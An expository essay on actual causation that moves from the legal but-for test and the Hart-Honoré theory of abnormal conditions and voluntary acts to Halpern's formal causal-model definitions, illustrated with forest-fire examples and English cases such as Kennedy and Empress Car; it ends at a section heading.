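# Normality and defaults in causation: from legal doctrine to formal models and definitions of AI harm

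## Two questions about causes: what made a difference, and what counts as the cause

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other, as when this match caused this forest fire or this drug caused this patient's death. General claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer" are about kinds of events instead. Courts often have to settle questions of actual causation before they can award damages or send someone to prison. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define actual causation exactly, and AI researchers now use the resulting definitions when they try to define harm caused by a machine.

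Every event depends on many others. A forest fire needs a spark, dry wood, undergrowth and oxygen, but a fire investigator asked for the cause will name the lightning or the arsonist and leave out the oxygen. So we can ask whether a factor made a difference to the outcome and, separately, whether it counts as the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people decide what counts as the cause by looking for abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts. If they were right, a causal judgment may already contain a view about what usually happens or what ought to happen.

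One example covers most of what follows. An arsonist drops a lit match in a forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. In one version, the wood is so damp that the fire needs both the match and the lightning to start. In the other, the wood is dry and either alone would have been enough.

### The but-for test and its failures

Courts mostly begin with the but-for test. Under this test, a defendant's act is a but-for condition of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the damp forest, the match and the lightning both pass, because removing either one would have prevented the fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it isolates something people care about when they assign responsibility, namely whether the act changed how things turned out.

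Even in simple cases, applying the but-for test means imagining what would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a defendant negligently destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns for want of one. We have to decide whether the life preserver would otherwise have stayed intact or been wrecked by the heavy seas anyway. The answer can change the verdict, and the test gives no rule for choosing it.

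The but-for test also gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case where everybody agrees about the facts. One is overdetermination, in which each of two factors is sufficient for the outcome, so neither is necessary. In the dry forest example, either the match or the lightning alone would have burned the forest. Neither is therefore a but-for condition, and a court that applied the test strictly would have to conclude that neither caused the fire.

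The other kind of case is preemption, in which one process causes the outcome before another can. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2013) takes an example from the legal theorist Richard Wright. Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Without the shot, Victoria would have died of the poison, so the shot fails the but-for test even though it plainly killed her. Paula's poison also fails the test, which happens to be the right result.

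Courts do not accept these conclusions from the but-for test. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920), which reached the Supreme Court of Minnesota, a jury had awarded Anderson damages against a railway for a fire started by its engines. The railway blamed independent fires of unknown origin. According to H2O's summary, *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Maire Railway Company*, the trial left unclear whether the railway's fire, the other fires or some combination had done the damage. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise the common law for judges, later adopted the Anderson approach. Its current Restatement of torts keeps the but-for test in section 26, and section 27 adds a narrow exception. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each is a factual cause. Earlier Restatements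 offered a looser alternative, whether the act was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but the Institute has since dropped it. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

Some lawyers think it matters where the other fire came from. In Occidental College's text of *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co*, the judges quote an 1898 rule that when two causes each trace back to a negligent person, both wrongdoers owe the full damages, partly because nobody can divide the loss between them. The dry forest is a harder case for this rule, because nobody is to blame for lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts almost always hold the human actor liable here too. But the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard,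 described a debate within the Institute over whether to bar recovery when the second cause was no one's legal wrong, on the ground that the harm would have happened without any wrongdoing. According to Anthony Sebok in *Damages*, the Restatement's section on this question leaves it open. The two sides can agree on how the fire burned while disagreeing about what follows when one of two sufficient causes is innocent.

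### Factual and legal causation, causal structure and causal selection

Lawyers usually separate such disagreements from questions about how the fire burned by splitting causation into two requirements. Factual causation, or cause in fact, concerns whether the conduct contributed to the harm, which lawyers usually decide with the but-for test. Legal causation, which American lawyers mostly call proximate cause, concerns whether a factor that did contribute also counts as the cause for purposes of liability. In *Regina v. Blaue*, the defendant stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, so he was clearly a factual cause of her death, but that does not settle whether he legally caused it.

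Legal causation has no test as crisp as the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual formulas (the cause must not be remote, the harm must not be unforeseeable, and the way one leads to the other must not be freakish) and calls them bromides. Lawyers also disagree about whether legal causation is a question of fact or policy. According to Fischer's *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, they commonly hold that cause in fact is purely factual, while the rules of proximate cause openly carry out policy decisions about how far liability should reach. Others think legal causation is also a matter of causal fact.

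Psychologists who study causal judgment draw a similar distinction. Causal structure is the pattern of what depends on what, and causal selection is picking out one or a few contributing factors as "the cause" and treating the rest as mere conditions. The legal and psychological distinctions don't match exactly. A court can hold two people to be legal causes of the same death, whereas a person who talks about *the* cause has normally narrowed things down further. But both distinctions involve selecting a few factors from the many that made a difference.

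Without some selection, the long list gets silly. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity, and certainly on there being air to breathe. If failures to act can be causes, the list must also include the Martians' failure to send spaceships to help Spain.

### Causal models

To see how much of this a formal theory can capture, we can write the forest fire as a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that give the value of each from the values of others. Three variables are enough for now. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, M is 1 if the arsonist drops the match and 0 if he doesn't, and F is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if it doesn't.

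L depends on the weather and M on the arsonist's psychology, but nobody needs to examine those causes to analyse the fire. The modeller represents them with exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model. A context is a particular setting of the exogenous variables. In the fire example, the lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match in the given context, so L = 1 and M = 1. L, M and F are endogenous variables, which means that the context and the equations determine their values.

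The damp forest and the dry forest differ only in the equation for F. The damp one gives what Halpern and Hitchcock call the conjunctive model:

F = min(L, M)

F takes the smaller of the two values, so there is a fire only if both L and M are 1. The dry forest gives the disjunctive model:

F = max(L, M)

Here F takes the larger value, and one source of fire is enough.

These are called structural equations, and the equals sign in them works like an assignment in a computer program. The left side gets its value from the right side, never the reverse. If a volcano sets the forest alight, that doesn't mean someone dropped a match.

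We can use the equations to work out what happens under an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0, leave everything else alone and solve again. In the damp forest this gives F = min(1, 0) = 0, so there is no fire. In the dry forest it gives F = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest burns anyway. This calculation is a formal version of the but-for test. It removes some of the vagueness in the life-preserver case because the modeller has to write down in advance which values each variable can take, although someone still has to choose those values.

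Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation with a causal model is not circular, because the model's equations describe only what would happen under various interventions, not which event caused which. They hold that once the variables are chosen, there should be an objective fact about these outcomes. Two people can accept the same equation for the dry forest and still disagree about whether the match caused the fire.

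### Halpern's definition of actual cause

The best-known definition of actual cause in such models comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and made it simpler. Under this modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given model and context if three conditions hold:

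1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that if W is held at its actual values w and X is set to x′, then φ does not happen. In symbols: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

X may be one variable or several. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". The minimality condition excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

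The second condition is the but-for test, and if W is non-empty, the test is applied with certain facts about the actual situation held fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes A as a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on something that is actually true. The imagined situation in which the outcome does not happen is called the witness world, because it shows that the outcome depended on the cause.

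In the damp forest, setting M to 0 makes F = min(1, 0) = 0 without holding any other variable fixed, so the dropped match is a cause. The lightning is a cause by the same calculation. The two together are not a further cause, because each is already a cause on its own.

In the dry forest, if M is set to 0, F is still 1. Holding L fixed does not change this, because L can only be held at its actual value, 1. So the match is not a cause by itself, and neither is the lightning. But if both M and L are set to 0, F = max(0, 0) = 0. The pair L = 1 and M = 1 is therefore a cause, and the match and the lightning are each part of it.

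Some readers will find this an odd thing to say about an arsonist. The 2001 and 2005 versions let one test the match while supposing there was no lightning, so they counted the match and the lightning separately as causes. Halpern grants that this is arguably a point in their favour, but those versions treat both forests alike, whereas the modified definition distinguishes them. He also observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense, so the arsonist's match can still be called a cause in the ordinary sense.

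The verdict can also change with the level of detail in the model. A modeller might add variables for whether the fire was started by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both. In fact it was started by both, so "lightning alone" and "match alone" each have the value 0. If those two values are held fixed and the match is removed, the fire doesn't start. The match is now a full cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning. Halpern argues that this is a good feature because a modeller who includes the mechanism evidently cares about it. Lawyers have tried something similar by asking whether the act was necessary for the harm to occur exactly when, where and how it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that with a fine enough description of the harm, everything becomes a cause of everything else.

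Detail of this kind is what solves the poisoning. Let P stand for Paula poisoning the tea, S for Sharon shooting, and D for Victoria's death. If the model has only these variables, with D = max(P, S), it has exactly the form of the dry forest, and Paula and Sharon come out alike. What is missing is the fact that the poison never got to work. So add a variable T for the poison taking effect:

T = min(P, 1 − S)

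D = max(S, T)

The poison takes effect only if Paula put it in and Sharon did not shoot. In the actual context P = 1 and S = 1, so T = 0 and D = 1. If we hold T at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, then D = max(0, 0) = 0, so Sharon's shot is a cause. If we instead set P to 0, S is still 1, so D is still 1, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that. The poisoning is not part of a larger cause either, because S is enough alone, so any set that contains both P and S fails the minimality condition. Halpern gives the same argument for two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, where Suzy's rock arrives first.

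Trial lawyers already do something like adding T. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, written with legal readers in mind, Halpern (2018) imagines two gunmen and a dispute over whose shot was fatal. A lawyer who wants to show that one of them was the killer presents evidence that the bullet entered from the left. The side of entry is a variable whose value depends on who fired the fatal shot.

The witness world for Sharon's shot is peculiar, however, because Victoria drinks the tea that Paula poisoned and nobody shoots her, yet the poison does nothing. The three conditions do not require a witness world to be at all likely.

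Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition, including his own, is the right one, and that the best one can do is to show that it is useful. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) adopt his definition in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* because it is clear and requires less computation. They give an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an outcome in a model, and they find it practical for models of up to 15 variables. They want the full list because measures of responsibility, blame and harm all require it as an input.

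### The oxygen

A full list of causes is where the trouble with selection returns. Go back to the damp forest and add a variable O, with value 1 if there is enough oxygen in the air and 0 if there is not. The fire now needs three things:

F = min(L, M, O)

In the actual context all three variables are 1. Setting either M or O to 0 prevents the fire, so the dropped match and the oxygen are both causes, with W empty in each case. The 2001 and 2005 versions give the same result, because Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions.

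The modeller can keep oxygen from counting as a cause by giving it no variable or by making it exogenous, since only endogenous variables can be causes. Halpern suggests this as one way to understand the lawyer's distinction between causes and conditions, where conditions are whatever the modeller has put in the background. For a fire on Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce, he would give it a variable. This approach seems sensible, but it requires someone to decide whether oxygen is background before applying the definition. Once O is in the model, nothing in the equation, the context or the three conditions distinguishes it from M, and swapping the two in min(L, M, O) doesn't change the results.

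## Abnormality: how the law separates causes from mere conditions

The philosopher John Stuart Mill would have accepted an equation that treats the match and the oxygen alike. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he observed that people commonly pick one of the things an event depended on, call it the cause, and call the rest mere conditions. He argued that the real cause is all of them together, and that we have "philosophically speaking, no right" to reserve the name for one.

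Mill is right for some purposes. Anyone who wants to predict or start a fire needs the full list of conditions, because the fire won't occur if any one of them is missing. An earlier entry on causation in law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this forward-looking use of "cause" as one of several. Courts mostly look backwards. Knowing that an arsonist was one of many conditions for a forest fire gives a judge little help in deciding whether he should pay for the damage.

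In *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), Hart and Honoré thought that people select causes on principles that a careful observer can state. They describe a cause as "something which interferes with or intervenes in the course of events" that would normally take place (quoted in Summers, *Commonsense causation in the law*, 2018). They said people look for abnormal conditions and voluntary acts. An arsonist's lighting a match may be both, while lightning can only be abnormal.

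As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré consider a condition abnormal if it is not "part of the usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". If a car crashes when its brakes fail, the running engine is also a but-for condition, since the crash would not have happened with the engine off. But only the brake failure is abnormal, because a running engine is part of how a car usually works. The distinction matters to Hart and Honoré because a factor present both when things go wrong and when they go as usual cannot explain why they went wrong.

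By the same reasoning, oxygen is a mere condition of the forest fire, because the air held just as much of it on all the days when the forest didn't burn. Abnormality shortens Mill's list, but it may leave more than one item on it. In the damp forest, for example, the match and the lightning both remain because both are abnormal.

### What counts as normal

Hart and Honoré held that normality depends on context. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory where the staff normally take precautions to keep oxygen out, one might well say that oxygen caused the fire. The equation could be the same as the one for the forest, with oxygen, fuel and a spark all necessary, but oxygen is normally absent from the laboratory.

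*Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) gives another example. If a hurricane hits a region that has never had one, people will call the hurricane the cause of the damage. In a region where hurricanes are common, people will instead cite the residents' unusual failure to protect their houses as the cause.

Hart and Honoré allowed that an abnormal condition can be a cause even if it is not an event. An icy road can cause an accident, and a lack of rain can cause a corn crop to fail. Omissions can also be causes. Driving in the dark without lights can cause a collision, because the missing lights are "an abnormal failure of a normal condition" and the collision would not have happened with the lights on. Headlights are normal at night only because drivers have adopted the practice of using them, and Hart and Honoré said that normality is very often a product of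 habit, custom or convention. The Martians' failure to help the Spanish Armada does not count as a cause of its defeat, because Martians have never been known to send spaceships to a naval battle and their absence was therefore normal.

Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India suggests that knowing a place and its customs may not be enough to determine what is normal there. A peasant may say that drought caused the famine. The World Food Authority may say that the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves, and treat the drought as a mere condition. Yet both can agree that either rain or reserves would have prevented the famine.

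Dray argues that value judgments affect what counts as normal, a conclusion that Hart and Honoré did not draw explicitly. The peasant compares this year with other years, and he sees his government's inaction as normal because he expects little from it. The Authority compares this government with what governments of similar means do, or even with what they ought to do. It also regards the drought as normal, because droughts come often enough that a government is obliged to prepare for them. Dray calls the Authority's standard the more morally demanding.

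Dray finds the same pattern in a dispute between two English historians over the causes of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor held that Hitler's foreign policy was aggressive but normal for a country that was potentially the greatest power in Europe. Taylor thought the abnormal thing, and the real cause, was that the other powers neither kept Germany weak nor helped it regain its natural weight. Hugh Trevor-Roper found Hitler's policies abnormal because he judged them by a much shorter and more recent period, in which he saw higher standards of international behaviour. Dray traces the disagreement to a difference between cynicism and idealism about world politics.

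Facts still matter in these examples. Once someone decides to compare this year with other years, rainfall records can settle whether the drought was unusual. But choosing other years as the comparison involves a value judgment that the records cannot justify.

### Explaining a harm and assigning responsibility for it

Hart and Honoré distinguished explanatory inquiries from attributive ones. In an explanatory inquiry, investigators don't yet know why a plane crashed, and may find that lightning struck it or that a part failed. In an attributive inquiry, everyone already knows that a mechanic neglected a fault and that the pilot could have corrected it in the air but didn't, yet people may still argue over whether to attribute the crash to the mechanic or the pilot. Courts mostly face attributive questions.

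Hart and Honoré held that the same principles govern inquiries that explain an event and inquiries that assign responsibility for it. Dray goes further. Suppose investigators explain a crash by the mechanic's negligence, and those who later inquire into responsibility name the pilot's error instead. Dray argues that at least one group has made a mistake, since both were looking for abnormal conditions and voluntary acts. People have different reasons for asking about causes, but on his view there is no special attributive kind of causation.

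The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron for an objection to carrying the criteria over from explanation to responsibility. The worry is that someone who was careless for a moment may then have to pay for a massive loss. Dray's argument doesn't answer this objection, because he is describing how people reason about responsibility, while Waldron is asking how courts should assign it.

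Hart and Honoré's partial answer is that saying someone caused a harm gives a reason to hold him responsible, but not a sufficient one. Under an old New York rule, a person who negligently let a fire spread down a row of houses had to pay only for the first neighbouring house it reached. Hart and Honoré insisted that such a rule limits responsibility without changing what caused the damage. A court can therefore spare a careless defendant without pretending that he didn't cause the damage, but only if the law provides such a rule.

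### "Common sense" in the English courts

English judges often say they decide legal causation by common sense. In *Yorkshire Dale Steamship Co v Minister of War Transport* (1942), Lord Wright said that judges must choose the real cause by "applying commonsense standards", and must understand causation as "the man in the street" would, not as a scientist or a metaphysician. Lord Reid said in *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953) that any valid logical or scientific theory of causation was "quite irrelevant" to legal liability. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court contrasted conduct that "sets the stage for an occurrence" with conduct that common sense regards as instrumental in bringing it about. Summers, who collects these remarks, complains that judges who appeal to common sense often fail to say which principles they are applying.

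The tort scholar Jane Stapleton calls appeals to common sense "vacuous camouflage". She and others hold that legal causation depends entirely on policy, such as the purpose of the rule that the defendant broke. Hart and Honoré thought it too early to give up on common sense. They suggested that judges, perhaps without realising it, were relying on abnormality and voluntary action, as ordinary people do. They accepted that policy also influenced decisions and claimed only that it did not fully explain them. In a 1999 case, *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co*, Lord Hoffmann came close to endorsing their view when he wrote that law and common sense both normally "attach great significance to deliberate human acts and extraordinary natural events".

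Hart and Honoré's weak point was their evidence. They reflected on how they themselves used causal words, without running surveys or experiments, and presented the result as the plain man's usage. Stapleton suspected that it was how lawyers talk. Another reviewer, David Howarth, remarked that they even claimed to report ordinary usage in German and American, which they did not speak natively. Summers agrees that the method was poor, but points out that the critics also relied on their own intuitions. He holds that psychologists' experiments have since supported both principles.

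Lipton suggests a way to test the link between law and common sense without first finding the right general theory of how people select causes. We can take a decided case, ask what we would ordinarily call the cause, and compare our answer with the court's. He admits this may seem disappointingly subjective, but any such theory would have to rest on the same judgments about particular cases.

Even if courts followed common sense perfectly, that would not show that they are right to do so. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that a person's responsibility should depend on common views about causation rather than on what causation really is. Hart and Honoré acknowledged that people who thoroughly understood the commonsense notions might no longer want them to dominate legal judgments. Summers therefore reads their book as explaining what judges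 do, without claiming that judges ought to do it.

### Causes that are perfectly normal

Lipton, a philosopher of science, accepts that people distinguish causes from mere conditions and that courts largely share their judgments. But he thinks Hart and Honoré misdescribed how people make the distinction, because many ordinary causes are neither abnormal nor voluntary. For example, sunlight warms a rock, and pneumonia kills an elderly man, as it does many elderly people. People seldom mention such causes when asked why something happened, but Lipton thinks this is because they assume the questioner already knows them.

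He proposes two conditions instead. A cause must significantly raise the likelihood of the effect, and it must mark a difference between the situation where the effect happened and a contrasting one where it did not. The question determines the contrast. The drought explains why the famine struck this year and not last year, while the lack of food reserves explains why it struck India and not countries that had them. On this account, the peasant and the Authority need not disagree about what is normal, because they are asking different questions.

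Hart and Honoré also described a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Their explanation was that the wife regards his condition as normal, while the doctor regards a diet that includes parsnips as normal. Lipton replies that the parsnips could explain the indigestion even if he ate them at every meal, and the ulcer could explain it even if most people had ulcers. The wife wants to know why he is ill at some times and not others, while the doctor wants to know why he is ill when other people are not.

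The likelihood condition is needed because abnormality alone would count too many conditions as causes. Smith drives very fast for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he had not sped earlier, he would have arrived at a different moment and missed the lorry. His earlier speeding was abnormal and a but-for condition of the accident, yet we would not call it a cause. Hart and Honoré discussed this case and noted that the speeding had not made an accident more likely. Lipton turns their remark into a general requirement.

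He also uses it to explain an odd pattern that Hart and Honoré noticed. A negligent driver runs over a pedestrian, and on the way to hospital a falling tree hits the injured man, who dies. Hart and Honoré said that the tree was a coincidence and that the driver did not cause the death. But if the tree had hit the man just before the driver did, they would say that the driver caused his death, even if he would have survived the collision without the earlier blow. Courts make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common-law rule that a defendant who injures someone with an abnormally thin skull is liable for whatever follows, however rare the condition. But a freakishly large natural event after the defendant's act ends his liability.

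According to Lipton, people judge how much an act raised the likelihood of the harm, as seen from the time of the act. They take everything that happened before the act as given, however strange, but they usually count later events only if they consider them normal. The driver who hits an already injured man therefore greatly raises his chance of dying, while the driver who hits a healthy man does not, if we leave out the tree.

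This is a good explanation, but it depends on a judgment about which later events are normal, so Lipton has not eliminated normality from his account. He also concedes that the account does not explain why people choose one contrast over another. He says that when someone asks why an accident happened, the natural contrast is often things going on as usual, and the difference between the two is usually some earlier abnormality. He therefore expects Hart and Honoré's account to give the right answer in many legal cases, even though abnormality fails as a general definition of a cause.

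### Departures from what the law requires

Something can be abnormal because it departs from a descriptive norm (what usually happens) or a prescriptive norm (what should happen). Stapleton objected that courts often care about departures from the "mandated course of events", which may be statistically normal. For example, even if most drivers on a certain road break the speed limit, a court can still find that one driver's speeding caused a crash. A theory on which causes are unusual seems unable to explain this.

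Summers accepts that the objection is valid against Hart and Honoré, who in his view considered only descriptive norms. But he denies that it shows a difference between legal thinking and common sense. Downloading pirated music breaks legal and moral norms even if most people do it, and such breaches also affect ordinary causal judgments. He relies on experiments in which people readily named a rule-breaker as the cause of a problem even though his conduct was entirely typical. So a judge who names a common but forbidden act as the cause may be reasoning as other people do, rather than hiding a policy decision.

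Hart and Honoré may have deserved less criticism than Summers allows. He quotes them describing certain omissions as failures to act in a way "expected or required by the norm", and "required" implies a rule about what people should do, whatever they usually do. Likewise, the Authority's complaint in the famine example makes sense even if governments in that region never keep reserves. The book seems to use both the statistical and the prescriptive senses of "normal" without clearly separating them.

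But Summers's reply creates a problem for Hart and Honoré, who wanted a finding of causation to supply a reason for holding someone responsible. If people call the speeding a cause partly because the law forbids it, that reason already includes some of the wrongdoing the court would consider anyway. Dray limits the problem. He grants that values help to decide what is abnormal, but denies that an inquirer must settle who was responsible before reaching a causal conclusion. The Authority can believe that governments ought to keep reserves before it knows whether this government's failure made any difference to the famine. Breaking a rule also doesn't automatically make someone a cause. Even if Smith was well over the speed limit before he slowed down, his speeding didn't cause the collision.

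## Voluntary human acts that break the chain of causation

Hart and Honoré's other principle is that a free, deliberate and informed human act is an especially strong candidate for the cause of what follows from it. If such an act comes after someone else's, it normally stops the earlier act from counting as the cause. Lawyers call the later act a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) and say that it breaks the chain of causation. The harm still depends on the earlier act, so the break changes legal causation but not the result of the but-for test.

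### The bracken fire

In Hart and Honoré's own forest fire example, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, B, who has no arrangement with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré said B's act displaces A's as the cause, but they would still call A's act the cause if a light breeze had revived the flames instead.

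The two stories have the same pattern of dependence, so that pattern cannot explain the difference between them. Let C be 1 if A throws the cigarette, P be 1 if B pours the petrol, W be 1 if the breeze blows and F be 1 if the forest burns. The equation is F = min(C, P) in the story with B and F = min(C, W) in the story with the breeze. In both, the forest survives if A does not throw the cigarette.

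Hart and Honoré said that a voluntary act can be the cause even if it was natural and probable, so it need not be abnormal. Abnormality could explain this pair of cases, because breezes are more common than people with petrol cans. But if people came to this forest every weekend to pour petrol on dying fires, B's act would be as ordinary as the breeze, and on Hart and Honoré's view it would still displace A's act as the cause.

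Unlike a natural event, a voluntary human act does not have to be abnormal to break the chain of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sets explosives against a prison wall, lights the fuse and leaves. The fuse goes out. Then either lightning relights it or a passing stranger does, for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and a guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the man did not legally cause the death in either version. The lightning breaks the chain because it is abnormal, while the stranger breaks it because he chose to relight the fuse, and would do so even if strangers often did such things.

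Ordinary people seem to share Hart and Honoré's intuition about the bracken, according to an experiment that Summers describes.

### Free, deliberate and informed

Each of the three adjectives has a technical meaning, and some of the meanings are surprising.

An act is *free* if certain kinds of pressure did not produce it. Hart and Honoré counted panic, legal obligation and moral obligation among these pressures. So someone who pulls a stranger out of a fire because he feels obliged to is not acting freely in their sense, although most people would call him a volunteer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further conditions that courts impose. The person must not be sleepwalking or moving by reflex. He must be a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk. He must also have a motive that the defendant did not supply.

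Stapleton called this definition "a remarkable departure from ordinary usage" and suggested that Hart and Honoré had narrowed the word to fit the decided cases. Summers found in 2018 that psychologists had not yet tested whether pressure of this kind changes people's causal judgments.

Hart and Honoré changed their definition of *deliberate* between editions. In 1959, they required the later actor to intend the consequence that occurred. In 1985, they called this a mistake and said it is enough that he treats the situation as an opportunity for some course of conduct of his own. Suppose that B only wanted a bigger blaze in the clearing and never meant to burn the forest. A would remain the cause of the forest's destruction under the first edition, but B would displace him under the second. The change therefore lets more earlier actors escape responsibility. Carelessness is still not enough,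 since courts usually require the later actor to have intended the harm or at least to have been reckless about it.

An act is *informed* if the person knows what he is doing. If B emptied the can onto the flames thinking it held water, his act would not break the chain.

It is harder to say how much a person has to know for a decision to count as informed. In *Field*, a recent English murder case, the defendant had won an older man's affection and knew that he would inherit from him. He secretly gave the man drugs to make him doubt his own sanity. Later he encouraged the man to drink a great deal of whisky, intending it to kill him, and the whisky and a sedative together did. The trial judge told the jury that the man's decision to drink was informed only if he knew that the defendant intended the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and compared the victim to a weak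 swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, accepts the verdict but criticises this reasoning. The swimmer is wrong about how dangerous the swim is. The drinker knew exactly what whisky was and how strong it was, and people who drink in company don't usually do so because they expect a companion to save them. He didn't know his companion's motive, but he knew what he was doing. If ignorance of someone else's motive makes an act uninformed, many ordinary choices are uninformed.

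### Four English cases

In *R v Pagett* (1983), Pagett used a teenage girl as a shield while he fired at armed police. The officers fired back and killed her, but the Court of Appeal upheld Pagett's conviction for manslaughter. It reasoned that the officers had acted in self-defence and to perform a legal duty, so their shots were not free acts in the sense required to break the chain of causation.

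*Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this unconvincing, because the shooting was voluntary and culpable enough for the victim's side to win damages for negligence. It seems odd to treat the same shot as a responsible act in a civil court and an unfree one in a criminal court. The longer list of conditions explains part of the difference. An officer who shoots negligently can owe damages even though his negligence is not the kind of deliberate wrongdoing that would displace the gunman as the cause, and the gunman gave him his reason to shoot. But this explanation relies on conditions other than whether the officer acted freely.

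*R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) is the clearest application of the rule. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. Kennedy was convicted of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that he was not guilty. Lord Bingham, quoted in *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, said that the criminal law generally assumes free will. He allowed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people acting under duress, deception or mistake, but nobody had argued that any of them applied to Bosque, so Kennedy had not caused him to take the drug.

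The prosecution's remaining argument was that Kennedy had "administered" the heroin. The Lords rejected this because Bosque "had a choice whether to inject himself or not", knew what he was doing, and did it. They also overruled an earlier case in which the defendant had held a belt tight around the victim's arm during the injection. According to a later Court of Appeal judgment, the general question in *Kennedy* was when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug himself. The Lords answered "never" if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult.

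The Lords' "never" applies even when the act is predictable. A man who asks for heroin and receives a loaded syringe is very likely to use it, and the Lords did not suggest otherwise, but they held that his act broke the chain. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that a person who craves a drug is a philosopher's standard example of someone who does not act freely. This objection challenges how the Lords applied the rule to Bosque. Someone who accepts it can still hold that a truly free choice would have relieved Kennedy of responsibility for the death.

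Nine years earlier the same court, the House of Lords, had reasoned quite differently in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a case about river pollution. The company kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A wall around the tank was meant to contain spills, but the company had run a pipe from the tank's outlet to a drum outside the wall. The outlet's tap had no lock. In March 1995 an unknown person opened it, and the whole tank emptied into the drum, the yard and then the river. Some local people opposed the business, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due the next day, so the person may well have acted out of malice.

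The company argued that whoever opened the tap had caused the pollution, and that the company itself had only created a situation in which someone else could do so. This is a good argument on Hart and Honoré's principle, but the Lords rejected it. Lord Hoffmann held that keeping the oil there was doing something, and that the statute did not require the company's act to be the immediate cause of the escape. According to the LCCSA's summary, *Environment Agency (formerly National Rivers Authority) v Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd* (1998), the important distinction was between ordinary and extraordinary acts of third parties. Vandalism is an ordinary hazard for someone who keeps oil beside a river. The Lords in effect applied the test of abnormality to a human act, whereas Hart and Honoré would have asked whether the act was voluntary.

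In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, Lord Hoffmann explained that when we ask about causes in order to attribute responsibility, the answer depends on the rule by which we attribute it. If the police had found the person who opened the tap, he could hardly have defended himself by pointing out that it had no lock. But a court applying a pollution statute to the company can find that it also caused the pollution. In *Kennedy*, the Lords said that *Empress Car* had not laid down general rules about causation. *Control over land and criminal pollution* (Horder, 2024) proposes another way to confine the decision, arguing that the company's control over its premises is a better basis for its criminal responsibility.

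In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk took his own life in a cell. The police admitted carelessness but argued that his deliberate act was the cause of his death. The House of Lords disagreed, because the police had a duty to guard against that very act, and the duty would be worthless if the act always ended their liability. The Lords halved the damages, however, because the man was partly responsible for his death.

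*Reeves* and *Kennedy* are compatible, but only because the defendants had different duties. The Lords did not need to find that the prisoner's choice was less free than Bosque's. So before a court can tell whether an act breaks the chain, it may first have to decide what the earlier actor was supposed to prevent, which is a question about prescriptive norms.

### Why a choice should make a difference

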